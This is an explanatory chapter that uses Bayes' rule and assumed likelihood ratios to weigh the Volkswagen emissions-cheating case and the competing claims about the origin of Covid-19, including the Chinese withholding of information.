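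The accusation has four parts: the cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, the company had designed them to, a group of employees hid this from regulators, and the company's leaders knew. Only the hiding makes it a conspiracy, since high emissions could come from a fault, and a design that favours the test could come from a generous reading of the rules.

### May 2014: the road tests

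The West Virginia University tests began because diesel cars in Europe were emitting too much on the road, according to the timeline in Thiruvengadam (2019), which comes from the team that did the tests. The sponsor, a research group called the International Council on Clean Transportation, wanted to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible, so it chose cars built for America's stricter limits. Nobody was trying to catch Volkswagen, and the sponsor had no reason to invent high readings because it was hoping for low ones.

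For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) drove three cars, which they called A, B and C, over five Californian routes with measuring equipment on board. A staff memo for the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Hearing on "Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations"* (2015) identifies the two cars with high emissions as a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat.

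| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A (Jetta) | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B (Passat) | 5 to 20 times the limit | Under 40% of the limit |
| C (another maker) | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on a mountain route | Not tested |

The measurements already ruled out several innocent explanations. A scan found no fault codes, so the cars weren't broken in any way their own computers could detect. Cold engines pollute more, but the road tests started with warm ones. Car A emitted more while it was burning soot out of its filter, but the increase was at most about 90%, far less than a factor of 15. The equipment also gave low readings for car C, so it wasn't simply reading high.

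Other facts favoured an innocent explanation. Car B met the emissions limit at a steady speed on flat motorways, as it would if its control system were too weak to cope with hills and traffic. Thompson and colleagues drew conclusions only about the three cars they had tested.

The most serious rival explanation was that the cars were tuned to do well under test conditions without recognising the test. Engineers can program the emissions controls to work best at the temperatures used in laboratories. This is common enough to have produced a lawsuit in England, in which about 1.6 million owners are suing most of the big carmakers. In the July 2026 judgment in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, Cockerill (2026) counts roughly 40 alleged devices. The owners say that only about seven of them recognise the test, as Volkswagen's did. The rest allegedly make the controls work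 well in the test and less well outside it.

### How often engine makers had cheated

The starting probability should come from the industry's record, which was bad. According to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), seven makers of heavy diesel engines, with 95% of the American market, settled charges that software in 1.3 million engines cut back the pollution controls at motorway speeds. Honda and Ford had settled defeat-device charges earlier that year, and General Motors in 1995. Volkswagen's American chief, Michael Horn, told Congress in 2015 that he had learned of a 1974 defeat-device issue at the company.

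These cases deserve somewhat less weight. Transport Topics' *EPA Fines Engine Makers* reported that the diesel companies denied breaking any law even as they settled, and their engines exceeded the limit by up to three times, not 35. The rate also depends on what counts as an illegal device. Cockerill notes that under the owners' reading of the European rules, nearly every diesel car of that period would contain one, while under some manufacturers' reading almost anything would be allowed as long as the car passed the test.

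Suppose there is a 10% starting probability that a given maker's diesel cars could recognise the test, and that a gap like the Volkswagens' would appear 90% of the time with software that does this and 15% of the time without it (all three figures are assumed). The likelihood ratio is then 6, and the gap raises the probability to 40%. It would raise a starting probability of 2% to 11%, and one of 30% to 72%. If large gaps were common among honest makers too, say 45% of the time, the ratio would be only 2, and 10% would become 18%.

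Of these figures, only the 72% might justify believing the accusation in May 2014, and it depends on treating the 1998 cases as typical. But all of them are far above the 2% at which an inquiry was worth opening in the earlier example.

### The explanations and the recall

California's Air Resources Board (CARB), which polices car emissions alongside the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), took the lead. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. Christopher Grundler, the EPA official responsible for vehicle emissions, testified that CARB received "multiple different stories", some about chemistry and some about physics, and all of them plausible (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations*, 2016).

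A changing story is weaker evidence of guilt than it seems, because honest engineers also try one idea after another when looking for a fault. In December 2014 Volkswagen offered a software fix and began a voluntary recall of about 500,000 cars. An innocent company was more likely than a guilty one to do that, so the recall should have lowered suspicion a little.

CARB let the recall go ahead but said it would test the repaired cars. That was the right test, because the repair should lower emissions on the road only if the company had found a real fault rather than invented a cover story. CARB began testing on 6 May 2015, found only limited improvement, and gave Volkswagen the results on 8 July.

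In the technical meetings that followed, Volkswagen came close to confessing. It disclosed a second set of engine settings intended to run only during official testing, according to the memo for the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The table shows how the probability of a defeat device changes from the road tests onwards, using assumed values for every likelihood.

| Evidence | Chance with a defeat device | Chance without | Starting from 2% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 30% |
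|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the road tests | | | 11% | 40% | 72% |
| The company recalls the cars | 50% | 80% | 7% | 29% | 62% |
| The recall hardly helps | 90% | 20% | 26% | 65% | 88% |
| The company discloses settings that run only in tests | 50% | 0.5% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

In July 2015 a cautious person and a suspicious one could still reasonably disagree about whether Volkswagen was cheating, but both should have supported taking the cars off sale. Even the lowest estimate of the probability, 26%, was above the 20% threshold for doing so in the earlier table. In August the regulators told the company that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the emissions.

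The refusal worked because the burden of proof was already on the manufacturer. To sell a car in the United States, a company has to list every device that alters the pollution controls and explain why it isn't a defeat device. The regulators only had to show that the company's account didn't fit the measurements, so they didn't have to find the relevant lines among millions of lines of software.

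### September 2015: the admission

On 3 September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to both agencies that it had installed a defeat device. CARB's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan* also records this admission. When the EPA publicly accused the company on 18 September, the probability had already passed even the 95% needed to accuse a named party. From then on, belief was the only reasonable verdict on the first two parts of the claim.

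Evidence for the conspiracy came later. The Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (January 2017) reports that the company agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States and to destroying documents. Its engineers had begun designing the engine in 2006, found that they couldn't make it both clean and attractive to buyers, and wrote software that recognised the published test. After the road tests, employees deliberately disclosed as little as possible. The 2014 software update that was supposed to help improved the cheating by using the angle of the steering wheel to detect the test, since laboratory technicians, unlike drivers, usually don't turn the wheel.

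Volkswagen's guilty plea is good evidence, because it cost the company billions of dollars. It also changes the meaning of the recall, which had looked like a sign of good faith. Still, it wasn't wrong to count the recall slightly in the company's favour at the time.

The long silence inside Volkswagen was almost no evidence of innocence. Assuming that 50 people knew for nine years, Grimes's formula gives only a 0.2% chance of a leak with his lowest leak rate and 10% even with his highest. Outsiders found the fraud because they could rent the cars and test the exhaust. According to the facts that Volkswagen accepted with its plea, an employee eventually defied instructions in August 2015 and told California regulators that the cars behaved differently during tests.

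The official statements varied in their value as evidence. Horn (2015) testified that he was told in spring 2014 of a possible emissions problem that the company could fix, and that as far as he knew, nobody in the American company knew of the software before the recall. That may well be true, since the people who wrote the software and those who devised the recall fix worked in Germany. Even a sincere spokesman can repeat a false account that others have given him.

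How far up the company knowledge of the cheating went is a separate question. At the hearing Chris Collins, a congressman and engineer, rejected the idea that a couple of rogue software engineers were responsible. He argued that if managers had believed their staff had suddenly solved the emissions problem, they would have tried to patent the solution. Companies sometimes keep inventions secret instead, so this is moderate evidence at best, but the prosecutors' case also suggested that responsibility went higher. They charged six people, including two men who had run engine development. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive, resigned in September 2015 and has denied wrongdoing, and the company's guilty plea doesn't establish what he knew.

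Even this well-documented account has inconsistent dates. The road-test report is dated 15 May 2014, but Horn remembered it being published at the end of April, and the Justice Department puts it in March. People often misdate things, so the mismatch is a weak reason to doubt the account.

Heavy Duty Trucking's *Cummins to Spend $2 billion in 'Defeat Device' Settlement* (2024) describes a later case. Cummins, one of the companies that had settled in 1998, reached a $1.675 billion settlement after the EPA found defeat devices through tests it introduced because of Volkswagen. A new accusation of this kind therefore deserves a starting probability above 10%, though nobody could have used this evidence in 2014.

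### Covid-19: four claims under one label

In late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan, a Chinese city of about 11 million people, noticed a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. Many of the first patients had worked at or visited the Huanan market, which sold seafood and some live wild animals. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the same city, had one of the world's largest collections of bat coronaviruses. People have since made at least four different claims about where the virus came from and what officials did about it.

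| Claim | What happened, if it is true | Does it allege a conspiracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural spillover | The virus passed to people from an animal, with no research involved | No |
| Research-related accident | Someone caught the virus while collecting or studying viruses, or it escaped from a laboratory | No, unless people knew and hid it |
| Withheld information | Officials kept back evidence about the origin | Yes |
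| Deliberate weapon | Somebody developed the virus as a weapon or released it on purpose | Yes |

A laboratory accident wouldn't be a conspiracy, because nobody would have planned it. It wouldn't need a cover-up either, because a researcher with mild symptoms could have infected others without anyone realising. But early in the debate, people called every explanation except natural spillover a conspiracy theory. In February 2020, 27 scientists signed a letter in *The Lancet* that condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". Peter Daszak, who organised the letter, ran an organisation that had passed American research money to the Wuhan institute, and the journal didn't publish a fuller statement of his interests until June 2021.

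The same month, the American senator Tom Cotton called for an investigation of the laboratories in Wuhan. He listed four possibilities on Twitter: a natural origin, which he thought most likely, an accident in ordinary research, an accident with an engineered weapon, and a deliberate release, which he thought very unlikely. *The Washington Post* reported that he was repeating a debunked conspiracy theory. In 2021 the newspaper removed "debunked" and "conspiracy theory" from the article, explaining that nobody had determined the virus's origin when the article was published or since.

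In March 2020 five virologists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they didn't think any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. Private messages that came out in 2023 show that some of them had been much less sure a few weeks earlier. They say new evidence changed their minds, while their critics say they wanted to protect their field. Either way, readers who took the paper as a neutral expert consensus trusted it more than they should have. People had also used the label "conspiracy theory" for both a laboratory accident and a bioweapon, so the poor evidence for a weapon seemed to count against an accident.

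### The starting odds of an accident

Most new epidemics start with animals. The influenza pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2009 did, and so did SARS, a related coronavirus that appeared in southern China in 2002. But the influenza of 1977 was nearly identical to a strain from about 1950, and most researchers think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Accidents have also caused smaller outbreaks. In 1967, workers in Germany and Yugoslavia caught the then-unknown Marburg virus from monkeys imported for laboratory use. SARS escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004.

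With so few cases, any starting figure is rough. The calculations below assume odds of 1 to 20, or about 5%, that an outbreak of a new coronavirus comes from research. That figure is not based on where the outbreak started, so the city can still count as evidence later.

### The evidence on each side

The best evidence for natural spillover comes from the market. Michael Worobey and colleagues mapped the homes of 155 people who fell ill in December 2019 and reported in *Science* in 2022 that they centred on the market, even for people with no known link to it. Investigators found traces of the virus in more than 70 samples from the market's floors, drains and equipment, many of them from the area where vendors sold live mammals. In 2024 another team reported in *Cell* that some of these samples contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch and transmit the virus. The market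 was one of only four in Wuhan that sold live wild mammals.

There is a counterargument to each point. Doctors initially looked for cases linked to the market, so they may have missed outbreaks elsewhere. The physicist Michael Weissman argued that patients without a link to the market lived closer to it than patients with one, which would be odd unless doctors had been searching the area around it. Worobey and the biologist Florence Débarre replied that the cases still centre on the market after allowing for such a bias. Finding traces of an animal and the virus together doesn't prove that the animal was infected, since sick people also touched the stalls.

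One argument for the market has weakened. In 2022 Jonathan Pekar and colleagues concluded from the two early branches of the virus's family tree that it had probably passed into people at least twice, which would be hard to reconcile with a single accident. They first calculated that the evidence favoured this over a single introduction by a factor of about 60, but corrected the figure to about 4 after an outsider found errors in their code.

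The best evidence for a laboratory accident is that the outbreak began in Wuhan. The virus's closest known relatives live in bats in southern China and Laos, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and staff at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had collected bat viruses in that region. In 2018 the institute was a partner in a grant proposal to alter related viruses, and some scientists think the changes it described resemble an unusual feature of the pandemic virus. The American defence research agency rejected the proposal, and nobody has shown that the work took place. When a World Health Organization (WHO) advisory group reported in June 2025, investigators had not found an infected animal from before the outbreak either, although in the earlier SARS outbreak they had found the virus in market animals within months.

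These points also have answers. SARS broke out far from the bats that carried its ancestors, because traders move animals long distances. American intelligence agencies found no indication that the institute had the virus, or a close ancestor of it, before the pandemic. The animals that mattered most were gone before anyone could test them, so the failure to find an infected one is weaker evidence than it would be after a proper search. Reports that some of the institute's researchers fell ill in autumn 2019 add almost no evidence, because the symptoms also fitted ordinary seasonal illnesses.

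The lack of witnesses coming forward is only weak evidence against a laboratory accident. Grimes's calculations about Covid-19 concerned a global hoax, which would involve many people. Only a handful of people, or nobody, might know about an accident, and witnesses in China have strong reasons to keep quiet.

### Why the published estimates differ so much

Several people have used Bayes' rule to turn this evidence into a probability. In January 2021 the physician Steven Quay started with a 1.2% probability of a laboratory origin and finished at 99.8%. This implies that the evidence, taken together, was about 41,000 times as likely if the virus came from a laboratory as if it did not. Rootclaim, a company founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf to settle disputed questions by probability, put the probability of a laboratory accident at about 90%.

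Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on the question, and Peter Miller, who had studied it as an amateur, accepted. They debated in three long video sessions, and in February 2024 both judges, one with a background in biology and the other in mathematics, decided for Miller, who argued for a natural origin. The blogger Scott Alexander compared six calculations by the debaters, the judges and observers. The highest and lowest results differed by a factor of about 10²³ (a 1 followed by 23 zeros). Even the results from people who hadn't taken a side in the debate differed by a factor of about fifty.

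The debate tested arguments against a well-prepared opponent, which most published estimates have not faced. But two judges are a small sample, and debating skill affects verdicts. Experts, like the judges, lean toward a natural origin, but they are less sure than Miller. In a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other specialists that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published in 2024, the average estimate was 77% for a natural origin and 21% for a research-related accident.

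People can disagree this much without anyone making an arithmetic mistake. The three imaginary analysts below all start from odds of 1 to 20 and accept the same facts. They differ only in how strongly they think each fact favours one side. All the figures are assumed.

| Evidence | Analyst who favours a natural origin | Analyst in the middle | Analyst who favours an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outbreak began in Wuhan | 5 to 1 for an accident | 20 to 1 for an accident | 50 to 1 for an accident |
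| The first known cluster was at a market with live wild animals | 1,000 to 1 for natural | 60 to 1 for natural | 3 to 1 for natural |
| No infected animal found | 1.2 to 1 for an accident | 2 to 1 for an accident | 5 to 1 for an accident |
| The virus's unusual feature and the 2018 proposal | No effect | 3 to 1 for an accident | 20 to 1 for an accident |
| **Probability of an accident** | **0.03%** | **9%** | **99%** |

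The final odds differ by a factor of more than 250,000, although none of the individual judgements looks absurd. The market figure affects the result most. If the middle analyst changes only that figure, to 3 to 1, the probability of an accident rises from 9% to 67%. At 1,000 to 1, it falls to 0.6%. Changing the Wuhan figure instead, to 5 or 50, moves the probability only to 2% or 20%.

So the main question is how likely a virus from a laboratory was to be noticed first at that market. The market had about 10,000 visitors a day in a city of 11 million, so a random infected resident would seldom have been there. Miller argued that it would be an enormous coincidence if a laboratory virus was first noticed there. Wilf replied that this virus spreads best in crowded, cold and damp markets, whatever its source. In June 2020, Beijing's first outbreak in almost two months centred on a wholesale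 market, and nobody thinks the virus originated there.

Extreme ratios also leave out the chance that the analyst has misunderstood the situation. The ratio is 1,000 to 1 if the market cluster had a 30% chance of happening after a natural spillover and a 0.03% chance after an accident. If we also assume a 5% chance that the records of early cases are so incomplete that they would be as likely to point to the market after an accident as after a spillover, the probability of seeing the cluster after an accident rises to about 1.5%, and the ratio falls to about 20. The same assumption lowers the middle analyst's ratio from 60 to about 15.

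With that correction and the middle analyst's other figures, the probability of an accident is 23% if one starts from 1,000 to 1 for the market, and 28% if one starts from 60 to 1. The same correction would also weaken the evidence for an accident, cutting a ratio of 20 for the virus's unusual feature to about 10. Analysts who make no allowance for such mistakes get extreme numbers from weak data. Analysts also get them by counting the home addresses, the samples and the first patients as separate evidence for the market, because one mistake about the early cases could undermine all three.

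### What officials and advisers concluded

The WHO's advisory group, a panel of 27 scientists, published its assessment on 27 June 2025. It judged that the weight of the available evidence suggested a natural spillover, either directly from bats or through another animal. It could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals in the markets, or information about work and safety conditions at Wuhan laboratories. The group was divided, with one member resigning that week and three others asking to have their names removed from the report.

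American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of Covid-19. By June 2023 the National Intelligence Council and four agencies leaned towards a natural origin, while the FBI and the Department of Energy leaned towards a laboratory origin. In January 2025 the CIA, which had been undecided, said that a research-related origin was more likely. The FBI had moderate confidence in its view, and the others had low confidence in theirs. In March 2025 two German newspapers reported that in 2020 Germany's foreign intelligence service had put the probability of a laboratory origin at 80% to 95%.

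"Low confidence" describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the conclusion. It means that the information is scanty, fragmented or doubtful. The CIA's statement is therefore compatible with a 55% or a 75% chance of an accident, and the agency added that both explanations remained plausible. The American agencies also share much of their information, so counting how many favor each explanation adds little.

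Government statements are no better as evidence. In April 2025 the White House replaced a federal website about Covid-19 with a page arguing for a laboratory leak, and the Chinese government published a paper suggesting that the virus might have started in the United States. Each government would have reason to blame the other whatever the truth was, so neither statement changes the odds much.

A natural spillover is more likely than an accident, but not by enough to treat it as established. People can reasonably believe it if they are ready to change their minds. An accident, at something like one chance in four, doesn't deserve belief but clearly deserves investigation. The main doubt is whether an investigation would succeed. If a missed truth is again counted as 50 times as bad as a wasted inquiry, an inquiry with an assumed 5% chance of finding the answer is worth opening only if the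 probability of an accident is above 29%. Without the Chinese records, another review of the same papers probably isn't worth much, but access to the institute's notebooks and the market's suppliers would justify an inquiry at almost any of the probabilities above.

### What China withheld

The evidence that Chinese officials withheld information is much stronger than the evidence about where the virus came from. In early January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the new disease, and health officials ordered some laboratories to hand over or destroy samples. Government laboratories had sequenced the virus more than a week before a Shanghai scientist, Zhang Yongzhen, allowed the sequence to be published on 11 January without official permission. The authorities closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification". Genetic data from the market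 appeared in an international database in early 2023 but soon vanished. The WHO's director-general said China should have shared them three years earlier.

This claim alleges a conspiracy in the neutral sense, and people should believe it. Some of the evidence comes from Chinese officials, who have confirmed the order to destroy samples and described it as a safety measure. Claims about how high the decisions went, or whether anyone was protecting a particular secret, need their own evidence.

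Officials had something to hide even if the virus came from the market, though many people infer a lab accident from their secrecy. A joint report by the WHO and China in 2021 said there were no verified reports of live mammals on sale at the market around the end of 2019. A few months later, researchers who had been visiting Wuhan's markets for another study reported that traders in the city had sold more than 47,000 wild animals, including raccoon dogs, between May 2017 and November 2019. They also reported that much of the trade was illegal, which gave local officials who had tolerated it good reason to keep quiet.

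If officials would have restricted information 95% of the time after an accident and 85% of the time after a spillover (both assumed), the secrecy has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 and raises a 25% probability of an accident to 27%. If they would have done so only 30% of the time after a spillover, the probability would rise to 51%. The 30% figure is hard to defend, because the Chinese government also hid the extent of the SARS outbreak, which came from animals, for months in 2002 and 2003. An adviser at the US National Institutes of Health also wrote emails about avoiding public-records requests, which is evidence of a wish to avoid embarrassment but only very weak evidence about events in Wuhan.

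### The weapon

The claim that somebody built the virus as a weapon, or released it on purpose, requires more things to be true than any of the others. A government would have had to choose to develop a virus that spreads uncontrollably and kills mostly old people, then release it in a large city. If the Chinese government did this, it attacked its own people first. An accident in a weapons programme is less strange, but that claim still needs evidence of both the programme and the accident.

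All the American intelligence agencies that investigated, including those that favour a laboratory origin, judged that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon and that Chinese officials did not know about it before the outbreak. The agencies would have had good reason to announce the opposite if they had found it, so their conclusion is stronger evidence than a Chinese denial. The WHO's advisory group found no scientific evidence of deliberate manipulation.

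Assume there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the virus came from a weapons programme and, if it did, a 1 in 100 chance that somebody released it on purpose in Wuhan. The probability of deliberate release by that route is then 1 in 100,000. Even if both figures were ten times larger, the probability would be 1 in 1,000, well below the threshold for an inquiry, so it is reasonable to set the claim aside.

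The reverse claim is no better supported. In March 2020 Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, suggested that the American army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. He had an official position and a large audience but offered no good evidence.
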